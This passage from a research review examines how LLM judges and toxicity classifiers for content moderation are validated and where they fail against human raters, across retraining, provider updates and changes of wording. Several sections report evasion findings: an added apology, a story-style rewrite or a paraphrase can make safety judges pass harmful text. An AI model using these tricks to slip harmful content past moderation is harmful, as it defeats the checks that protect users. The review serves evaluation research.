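3. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
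4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's result is higher than the person's reduced result by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The share of raters that the model beats is its winning rate, and it passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that the model does at least as well as one crowd worker on 85 of 100 items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 80. These add up to 165, so 65 items must be ties. The model is ahead on 20 items and the worker on 15. Score each item 1 if the worker is ahead, −1 if the model is ahead and 0 for a tie. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.59. With the allowance of 0.1,

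t = (−0.05 − 0.1) / (0.59 / √100) ≈ −2.5

A t below about −1.7 is significant at the usual 5% level before correcting for multiple tests, so the model would normally beat this worker. Most of this t of −2.5 comes from the allowance. Without it, t is about −0.8, and the model's small lead could easily be luck. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the model would get the same t even if the numbers were reversed and it trailed 80 to 85. A pass therefore means the model is good enough given what it saves, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person.

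Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. This is a fairly generous way to count, since many combinations of model and prompt had a chance to pass on each dataset. The results also depended heavily on the size of the allowance, with models failing on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05 and passing on nearly every one when it was above 0.3.

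None of the ten tasks was content moderation. The closest was probably one in which experts rated the emotional support that chatbots and people gave to queer teenagers. Every model passed on the question of whether a reply was sensitive, but every model failed on four of the other nine questions. An overall pass can hide failures on parts of the task.

When harmful posts are rare, a judge that never flags anything could also pass on a random sample. Calderon and colleagues note this problem in a dataset where raters gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. They propose giving more weight to items whose majority label is rarer, so that the few harmful items count as much in total as the many acceptable ones.

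### How a judge can pass and ignore a minority

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible result when the labels are categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The judge ties with the left-out rater if she voted with the majority; otherwise, more of the remaining raters agree with the judge than with her.

Suppose five people rate many lines like "At last, a film where the dykes win." Four call every line toxic, and the fifth, a lesbian critic, finds them all acceptable. A judge that flags every line passes the test easily despite disagreeing with the critic every time. Raters who dissent often differ from the others in background, so this disagreement matters more than it would if they were just careless.

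Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that, with hate speech, often only a single rater from an underrepresented group notices what is offensive. For such tasks they propose giving more weight to items that only one rater flagged or to raters from minority groups, or changing how the test measures alignment.

Giving some raters extra weight makes it easier for a judge that shares their view to pass, but it is less effective at stopping a judge that ignores them. If a judge wins or ties on every item, changing how much each item counts won't alter that. Giving the critic extra weight doesn't help either, because the test sets her label aside when it compares her with the other raters, and none of them shares her view. If two of the five raters shared it, each would support the other, and a large enough weight could make the judge lose to both. A panel therefore needs at least two members of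 any group whose view should affect the result.

### Do the human labels measure harm?

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question whether agreement with people is the right test. They argue that researchers adopted LLM judges on four assumptions that nobody had examined closely enough: that the models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap.

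Their tools come from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for abstract concepts such as intelligence or democracy. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. A broken scale that always shows 70 kilograms is perfectly reliable but not valid. Chehbouni and colleagues use a list of seven kinds of validity, which can be put as questions about a judge of harm:

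| Kind of validity | Question about the judge |
|---|---|
| Face | Do its verdicts look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover every relevant aspect of harm? |
| Convergent | Do they match other measures of harm, such as human labels? |
| Discriminant | Do they track harm and not something else, such as rude words? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes, such as users leaving a discussion? |
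| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know about harmful content? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on them? |

An agreement score is evidence only of convergent validity, and only if the human labels are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they always are, and give the example of SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries often used to validate LLM judges. SummEval's raters were given a definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested LLM judges against those ratings. The judge received no definition of fluency in one paper, a new definition in another, and the original in the third, which described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The scales also differed. A high correlation in such a test doesn't show that the judge and the raters were measuring the same thing. Toxicity ratings have a similar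 problem, since Perspective's raters used a looser definition than the one Jigsaw published.

Discriminant validity is the more serious gap for judges of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge call it harmless. The judge had apparently learned that apologies usually come with refusals. That shortcut would usually give the right answer in ordinary test data, so a validation sample drawn from the same data would not expose it.

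The paper argues against treating one agreement figure as proof that a judge detects harm, but it reports no new experiment. It also doesn't show that people would do better than an automated judge, because much of its critique applies equally to them. Vague instructions and inconsistent definitions make human moderators unreliable too, and few moderation teams could show that their decisions meet all seven standards.

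### Items with more than one defensible label

Taking a majority vote assumes that each item has one right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that is false. A rater may think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for the film review line, but the form makes her choose one, so her answer looks the same as that of a rater who is certain.

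Agreement scores become misleading if people and models resolve such cases differently. Raters and a model might both accept either label, but when forced to choose one, the raters might tend to answer "not toxic" while the model answers "toxic". The scores would count this as disagreement about the text. A different model could match the raters' forced choices but be worse at identifying which labels are reasonable.

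In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual validation method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by methods that allow an item to have several reasonable labels.

An earlier version includes an example with online comments. The data combined the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many of the people who gave them would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' decisions about whether to remove a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6% of the time. If 30% would have, Claude matched them 55% of the time and Mistral 84%. The usual agreement score favoured Claude in both cases. Nobody knows the real percentage because the raters were never asked whether they would also accept "toxic", so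 the example can't settle which model is better. It does show that the ranking can depend on that percentage.

This is fairly easy to fix in new data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every label they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for ambiguous items. Collecting more ratings per item also helps. In their simulations, decisions based on a single rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items.

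However, disagreement among people can't explain most of the errors made by Epstein and colleagues' second filter, which was meant to remove posts that readers would find hard to understand. It removed 53,269 posts, about 27 times as many as the NSFW filter. Its accuracy was 70% against the majority vote of three researchers, and still only 74% on posts where all three agreed.

### One text, several criteria

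The right label for a text can change when the rule changes. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses a harmful intention but contains no instructions, so it breaks a rule against violent intentions and complies with a rule against explaining how to commit violence.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether LLM judges can apply such rules separately. They had four models judge the same texts by three criteria: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author intends or endorses harm, and whether the text contains details someone could use to cause harm. The texts came from four existing moderation datasets, whose labels mix these criteria.

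On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, all four models scored at least 90% accuracy against the original labels. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 69% when they applied only the intention criterion, and to 63% or 64% when they applied only the criterion of usable detail. For texts that should get different verdicts under these two criteria, the models got both verdicts right only 6% to 17% of the time. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, so the models were mostly giving the same answer under both criteria. Llama 3.1, for instance, flagged the question about killing under both.

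High accuracy also hid failures on single criteria. On a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate at applying the intention criterion but found only 33% of the comments that broke it. Few comments broke it, so missing most of those had little effect on accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score each text on six features, such as how offensive the words are and how detailed any instructions are, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into labels. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels. To check the labels, five people labelled 200 of the texts themselves. Their majority vote matched the derived labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intention and 98% for usable detail. The labels for usable detail thus look reliable, but those for intention are less certain, and the individual raters agreed with each other only 71% of the time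 on intention. The tests also covered only four models, two of them small or old by current standards, and clearer prompts might improve the results.

Still, the results cast doubt on whether an operator can change the rules a guard model or LLM judge applies by rewriting the prompt, which is a common reason for preferring these models to older classifiers. A model may keep applying its general sense of harm even after the prompt changes. An operator who changes the rules therefore needs to validate the judge again, using texts that the old and new rules classify differently.

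## How much do automated judges disagree with human raters?

People who label harmful content often disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier studies in which raters of Wikipedia talk-page comments reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5, and researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached only 0.38.

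Raw agreement percentages can hide disagreement among raters. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. In that study, 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by most of their raters, but only 1.3% by all of them. At least one rater therefore disagreed on roughly three quarters of the tweets that the majority labeled hate speech.

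### Error, unclear rules and different values

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it badly, such as by judging a whole conversation when they were told to judge only the chatbot's reply. The rules may be unclear, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't mention quoting it for teaching. Or raters may hold different views about what is harmful.

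Three raters might label the line "At last, a film where the dykes win" as toxic for different reasons. One might have clicked too fast, another might not know whether the rules cover slurs that a group has reclaimed, and a third might believe that nobody should use the word. Better training and checking would help with the first rater, and clearer rules would help with the second. The third rater has made no mistake, so the operator has to decide how much her view should count.

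Readers can't tell from the labels alone which kind of rater gave them. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people are often wrong about why they decided something. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a small, readable model to imitate each rater. A program marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, and the model learns which concepts lead that rater to answer "unsafe". These models predicted the labels of LLM judges with over 80% accuracy. Comparing the models can show that two raters treat mentions of weapons differently, though not always why. It is also hard to tell whether raters disagree because the rules are unclear or because their values differ, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

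For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers label almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. They then examined the apparent disagreements and found that many were defensible alternative readings. Their form asked for a detailed account of what each comment implied, which allows more good answers than a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic".

### Scoring a judge against each rater

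Gordon and colleagues measured how much disagreement among raters matters for a toxicity classifier. They used a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, most with four to ten ratings each. They compared each of the classifier's verdicts with the opinions of individual raters, rather than with one reference label per comment.

They first had to remove careless errors. They define a rater's primary label as the one she would give most often if she saw the same comment many times and forgot her earlier answers. The dataset includes about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which a person labelled the same comment again. If p is the chance that a rater departs from her primary label, her two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The share r of repeat ratings that differ is therefore

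r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, so p is about 0.176. Now suppose that 60% of the ratings of one comment are "toxic". Some of these are slips by people who usually think otherwise, and some of the "not toxic" ratings are slips too. If q is the observed share of "toxic" ratings, the share s of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is

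s = (q − p) / (1 − 2p) = (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65

A 60–40 split becomes roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement on such a comment remains after the correction.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a classifier with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. They measured its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels but 0.726 against the primary labels of individual raters. Its recall fell from 83% to 50%, while its precision hardly changed. Recall fell because raters gave many of their "toxic" ratings to comments that most people found acceptable, and a classifier trained on majority labels marks those comments as non-toxic.

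Most of this drop comes from differences in people's settled opinions about harm, not from the classifier. An imaginary judge that always gave the majority label would score a perfect 1 against the majority labels but only 0.734 against the primary labels. That isn't a strict ceiling, because this judge answers only yes or no, and one that ranked comments by the share of people who object could score higher. A second method of estimating the slips gave 0.806 instead of 0.734. How much settled opinions differ depends on the subject. The same kind of judge would be 99.7% accurate at identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but only 62.6% accurate at rating the credibility of news articles.

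Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no credit for a label that a rater would have accepted but did not choose. The agreement scores that Guerdan and colleagues criticised have the same limitation.

### Who the raters are

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item than usual to study how people's backgrounds affect their labels. In the more detailed of their two collections, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 people's ratings, about 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". These raters still disagreed a great deal, and the team found that some demographic characteristics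 influenced the ratings more than others.

Each conversation also has a label from one of the in-house experts who write guidelines for raters, and a panel of five checked that label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. A judge that perfectly matched the experts would be only 66% accurate by the crowd's labels. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares the two sets of labels, argues against simply treating the experts' answers as the truth.

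Raters' beliefs can affect their labels more than their demographic group does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and another 173 rate 571 posts, and asked both groups about their politics and attitudes. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive than others did. Conservative raters were more likely to see racism in posts written in African American English, and found swearing more offensive. Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, and differed only slightly on the anti-Black ones. A panel balanced by race could therefore still give quite different labels depending on its members' beliefs.

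Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale and 0.17 with those of people low on it. The difference just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056), and the team calls this part a pilot study. Both correlations are low, so Perspective was a poor guide to either group's opinion of these posts.

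### How close language models come

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, found that GPT-4's safety ratings of the DICES conversations had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, higher than the median human rater's 0.51. But GPT-4 could not predict when one demographic group would find a conversation less safe than another group did. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4's ratings were closer to some groups' ratings than to others'.

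More recent comparisons vary widely:

- In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o matched the majority vote on the severity of harm 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. On labels for models' answers it averaged 92%, with a kappa of 0.79.
- In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o's average kappa with human labels was 0.64. Counting near misses such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe" as smaller errors raised it to 0.67.
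- In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Llama Guard 3 agreed with five human raters 77.7% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with each other 75.5% of the time.
- In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), LLM judges agreed with people only 62% to 71% of the time overall. Every judge was below 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

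Much of this range probably comes from differences in the tasks and labels. Some kinds of harm are more obvious than others, and a majority vote is easier to match than one person's rating because it smooths out individual opinions. These judges are also no longer the newest models. A better model could close part of the gap, but it couldn't agree with both raters when they give opposite answers.

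A model might instead predict how opinions will divide. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to make such predictions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a more direct approach, in which separate LLM judges rate images from the perspective of 30 demographic groups, such as Asian women of Generation X. GPT-4 failed to predict group differences, which is a reason to check these simulated opinions against those of real people in each group.

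### When moderators overrule each other

Expert moderators can also disagree, even though they have more experience than paid raters of the communities whose posts they label. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of one popular Reddit community whose moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Their kappa was 0.46, which is modest agreement for people enforcing the same rules in the same community.

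*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines disputes in 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities over five years. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. About one case in seven was disputed. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones, and hate speech, harassment and coordinated raids by outsiders were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed over rules about formatting or spam.

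Most of these disputes were people correcting simple programs. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human. (The paper also reports that bots were involved in just 46% of disputes, but that figure seems to count individual actions.) Moderators probably disagree with each other more often than the 8% suggests, since the log shows a disagreement only if a second moderator looks at the comment and acts.

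When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 more days of experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It could also mean that senior moderators feel freer to overrule others, whether or not the reversal is right.

The team then asked six language models to approve or remove 24,000 comments, giving them the community's description and rules. The moderators' last action counted as the right answer. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the results for approvals and removals. Half of the comments had ended up removed, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5 overall. The best model, Llama 70B, scored as follows:

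| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Only humans acted, no dispute | 0.61 |
| A human overruled a bot | 0.59 |
| Humans overruled each other | 0.51 |
| A bot acted, no dispute | 0.51 |

On comments that divided the moderators, the model did about as well as chance. This is little evidence about its judgement, since the moderators didn't agree on the answer either. Its score of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions is more worrying. However, the models were given only the comment, without the conversation around it, and moderators often remove a whole thread regardless of what each comment says. The communities were also mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs. The result is a reason for caution about using models to judge isolated comments, but it doesn't show how a model would do with the full thread.

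### Reasons that the form leaves out

Rating forms usually offer a few fixed kinds of harm. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) looked at what raters write when they can also explain their ratings. In the study, 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. The form asked whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent. It also had space for comments, and the raters left 5,372 of them.

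In many comments, raters gave reasons that fit none of the three categories. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, in 233 comments, including some about images they had not marked as harmful. One wrote "Scary without knowing it is paint" about an image that seemed to show blood. Others were disturbed by faces that the image generator had accidentally distorted, a flaw that developers usually treat as a quality problem, not a safety problem. Raters also judged the prompt, although they were instructed to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

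These reasons can affect a rating without appearing in the data. If some raters flag an image for its racist prompt, a classifier that receives only the image will learn to associate harmless features with harm.

The form also asked raters to score, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, and Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Women gave higher ratings than men on both questions, and the difference remained when the team left out sexual and gender-related images. Most forms ask only whether something is harmful, so raters have to guess whether the question means harmful to them or to others. A third of the raters wrote no comments, so the study is better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common they are.

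### Should the majority decide?

An operator has to either remove a post or leave it up, and some people will object either way. Following the majority label overrules the fewest raters, gives everyone an equal vote, and is easy to explain. Any other method requires someone to decide whose opinion gets extra weight, and dissenters aren't always the people the content hurts. Sap and colleagues found that people with racist beliefs were more tolerant of anti-Black posts, so a rule that protected every minority opinion would protect theirs too.

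Giving each rater an equal vote is less fair when the same people lose every time. If most raters object to reclaimed slurs, the posts removed will mostly be by members of the group that reclaimed them. The majority can also be too lenient. Goyal and colleagues found that Black and LGBTQ raters judged comments more toxic than other raters did, so a majority label could leave up comments that these groups experience as abuse. The raters also may not resemble the site's users, since they are whoever took the job.

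*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement in datasets is a gross oversimplification. Oesterling and colleagues object that a majority vote treats careless errors, unclear rules and different values the same way. A majority vote works well against careless errors, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't clarify an unclear rule, and when raters' values conflict, the result depends on who was on the panel.

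A majority label is therefore a reasonable policy for content that affects most people in similar ways, such as gore. It is much harder to defend for slurs and attacks on a minority, whose members are harmed most by both false positives and false negatives but cast few of the votes. There, the operator should choose the panel deliberately and publish how the votes divided, which would also help to identify cases for escalation. Gordon and colleagues point out that a pilot of about 1,000 items, each with several ratings, is enough to estimate how many people even a perfect majority-following judge would overrule, so an operator can run one before building the judge.

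## Does the verdict hold when the wording, model or source changes?

An automated verdict can change even when the content is equally harmful, because operators retrain their judges, replace them and use them on new kinds of text, and writers can phrase the same content in many ways. Human raters are inconsistent too. In the Jigsaw data that Gordon and colleagues analysed, raters who labelled a borderline comment again changed their answer 29% of the time. Programs ought to be more consistent than people because they don't get tired or distracted.

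### Retraining the same classifier

Training a classifier depends partly on a random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published one and ran them on four datasets.

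At least two versions gave opposite verdicts on 34.2% of the texts. For a second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's comments, the figure was 23.9% across the 16 versions kept.

This doesn't mean that retraining would change a third of all verdicts. A text counts as contested even if 34 versions flag it and only one passes it, and adding more versions can only raise the total. Two randomly chosen versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts, or 6.9% for the Jigsaw-trained classifier. Suppose 5 of the 35 versions flag a text and 30 pass it. The chance that a random pair disagrees is then

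(2 × 5 × 30) / (35 × 34) ≈ 0.25

which is close to the average for the contested texts. So even on these texts, a large majority of versions usually agreed. For an operator who retrains once, the relevant figure is 8.3%, or about one verdict in twelve.

The versions might disagree less often on ordinary posts, because researchers designed these four datasets to be hard for classifiers. The published version was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of them. But two versions still disagreed on 6.8% of the texts in the fourth, where the published version was 83% accurate.

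The versions disagreed more on texts that had divided human raters, so some of the instability probably comes from borderline content. But they also disagreed on texts that the raters had judged unanimously, where a person would be unlikely to make the same mistake. The Jigsaw-trained versions disagreed on racist texts more than twice as often as on texts attacking women or men.

Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose verdicts depend on the random seed used in training to a court judge who flips a coin. They argue that such a verdict violates freedom of expression and fair procedure even when it is correct, because no rule explains it. If one version flags a film critic's line and another passes it, the critic can't find this out, and the site's operator can do so only by training several versions.

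Comparing a deployed classifier to a coin flip is a little unfair, because the classifier gives identical posts the same verdict. Human review also depends on luck, because moderators differ. However, one moderator's quirks affect only the posts that person reads, while a classifier's random seed affects every post on the site.

### When the provider changes the judge

Many operators use a judge that runs on another company's servers, and the company can retrain it without telling them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of such updates to Perspective. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings used to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. The set came with Perspective scores from 2020 or earlier.

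When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023, the number of toxic beginnings had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public ranking that had been running for less than six months. Results on the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank, though the least toxic models hardly moved. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A 12-place jump from such a small change suggests that many of the models were too close to rank reliably.

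A researcher who scores a new model today and compares it with an older model's published score may find an improvement that comes entirely from the update to the judge. For one recently published method of reducing toxicity, rescoring the same outputs lowered the average score of the worst ones from 33.2% to 23.6%.

Updating a judge can improve it, since slurs change and Jigsaw had known biases to correct. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't check the old and new scores against fresh human labels, so the newer version may well have been more accurate. But users could neither keep the old version nor find out what had changed. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published no log of changes and announced updates only in an online group, where it said it could not announce them all.

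When Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat or check the studies that relied on it. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a replacement with Perspective, but not to score new texts. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could create the same dependence, because the model behind its default name may change at any time. Until there is a shared replacement, they recommend models with downloadable weights, which users can keep running unchanged.

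A hosted LLM judge can change its verdict even without an update. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 LLM judges which of two responses was safer, then repeated the test with the same settings. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 3.1%, while one Mistral model changed none. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change the verdict when the judge finds the two responses almost equally safe. The changes mostly cancelled out, so no model's overall win rate moved by more than one percentage point. That is consistent enough for comparing models, but the verdict on a single post could still change if the judge ran again.

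### The same content in a different style

For Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, the question was whether style alone affects a verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from chatbots and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the responses were. Four automated judges then labelled everything. The stories caused the most trouble:

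| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 50): original → story | Harmless responses flagged (of 50): original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

HarmBench's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, the largest increase in the experiment. The story style acted much like a higher threshold for the first three judges, which flagged fewer of both the harmful and harmless responses. Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more. Bulleted lists made all four judges a little more accurate. With only 50 harmful responses, a difference of one or two is probably noise, but HarmBench's 12 extra misses are hard to attribute to noise.

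Rewording a single sentence can change the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard model that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98, where 1 is completely safe. It scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which counts as unsafe, although both sentences are refusals. The model may have reacted to the word "unsafe".

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on paraphrased responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase flipped the original verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the responses a model had confidently judged safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe, depending on the model. The higher figures probably rest on a small number of responses, and some paraphrases may have softened the content, since a small language model both wrote and checked them. The imbalance is still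 worrying, because a harmful text can get through if just one version of it looks acceptable.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target made the models more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe". So they based the target on how the scores were spread. For example, if a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, which kept it close to the less safe majority. This reduced Llama Guard 3's average flip rate from 45% to 25% and raised its accuracy on a standard test from 72% to 75%.

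The improvement carried over only partly to styles Llama Guard 3 had not trained on, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In those styles, it flipped fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts (37% instead of 58%) but more of its confident "safe" ones (10% instead of 6%).

### The effect of an apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested in two ways whether judges treat an apology as a sign of safety, a shortcut that had worried Chehbouni and colleagues.

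In the first test, each judge compared a response with the same response preceded by an apology for being unable to respond. The correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology, giving the apology a net advantage of up to 98%. For GPT-4o, the advantage was 83%. Command R preferred the version without the apology, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

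Because the two responses were otherwise identical, even a very slight preference for apologies could decide every comparison. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that an apology would make 98% of harmful responses pass as safe.

The second test is closer to normal use. Judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers then added an apology to every response from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The effect is much smaller, but it could still reverse the ranking of two models that are about equally safe. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, changing one judge's win rates by 29 points. Longer wording had almost no effect, although many researchers expect LLM judges to favour it.

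The judges that agreed most with people were not always the most resistant to such changes, so a judge with a high agreement score may still be using the shortcut.

### Choosing a different judge

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six more recent LLM judges. GPT-4o mini answered 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. It also answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as assessing whether someone qualifies for a loan. The researchers translated the requests and answers from English into five other languages. Each judge then said whether each answer was safe, and the researchers measured how well its verdicts matched across the six languages:

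| Judge | Violence: alpha (overlap) | Regulated advice: alpha (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 (95%) | 0.46 (87%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 (97%) | 0.51 (98%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 (94%) | 0.58 (80%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 (95%) | 0.29 (99%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 (85%) | undefined (100%) |
| Command-A | 0.37 (95%) | 0.09 (98.67%) |

Overlap is raw agreement, and alpha is agreement corrected for chance. Alpha was higher on violence for every judge where the comparison is possible. One reason is that most of the answers about violence were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to recognise as safe in any language.

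Command-A's results for regulated advice look contradictory. Its verdicts on two translations of the same answer matched 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was almost zero. Observed disagreement was 0.0133. If d is the disagreement expected by chance, then by the formula for alpha

0.09 = 1 − 0.0133 / d, which gives d ≈ 0.0146

With two labels, d, the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts differ, is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts with the rarer label. This gives a p of about 0.7%, so only about 13 of Command-A's 1,800 verdicts were "unsafe". If those 13 had been distributed at random, its verdicts would still have matched about 98.5% of the time.

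The skewed labels therefore explain nearly all of the high overlap. The low alpha does reflect real inconsistency, because when Command-A called an answer unsafe in one language, it did the same in another only about one time in ten. But 13 unsafe verdicts are very little evidence. If Command-A had called two more answers unsafe in all six languages, its overlap would have been the same and its alpha would have been about 0.5. So this test can't show how consistently Command-A recognises unsafe advice, because the model almost never called an answer unsafe. GPT-4o mini never did, so its overlap is 100% and its alpha is undefined.

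The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write ten English variations of each answer about regulated advice. Command-A's alpha was again low, at 0.08, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was the highest, at 0.65. But some variations were more confident than the original and others more cautious. A more cautious answer to a financial question is arguably safer, so a judge might have been right to change its verdict.

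Agreement between different judges was worse. For regulated advice in English, alpha across the six judges was −0.04, slightly less agreement than chance would produce, compared with 0.60 for violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, while the others mostly labeled it safe. Haiku's labels arguably fit the prompt better, because the prompt listed advice in regulated areas, where bad guidance can do harm, as an example of unsafe content. The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show which judges were right. But an operator who replaced one of these judges with another could go from blocking most financial advice to allowing nearly all of it under the same policy.

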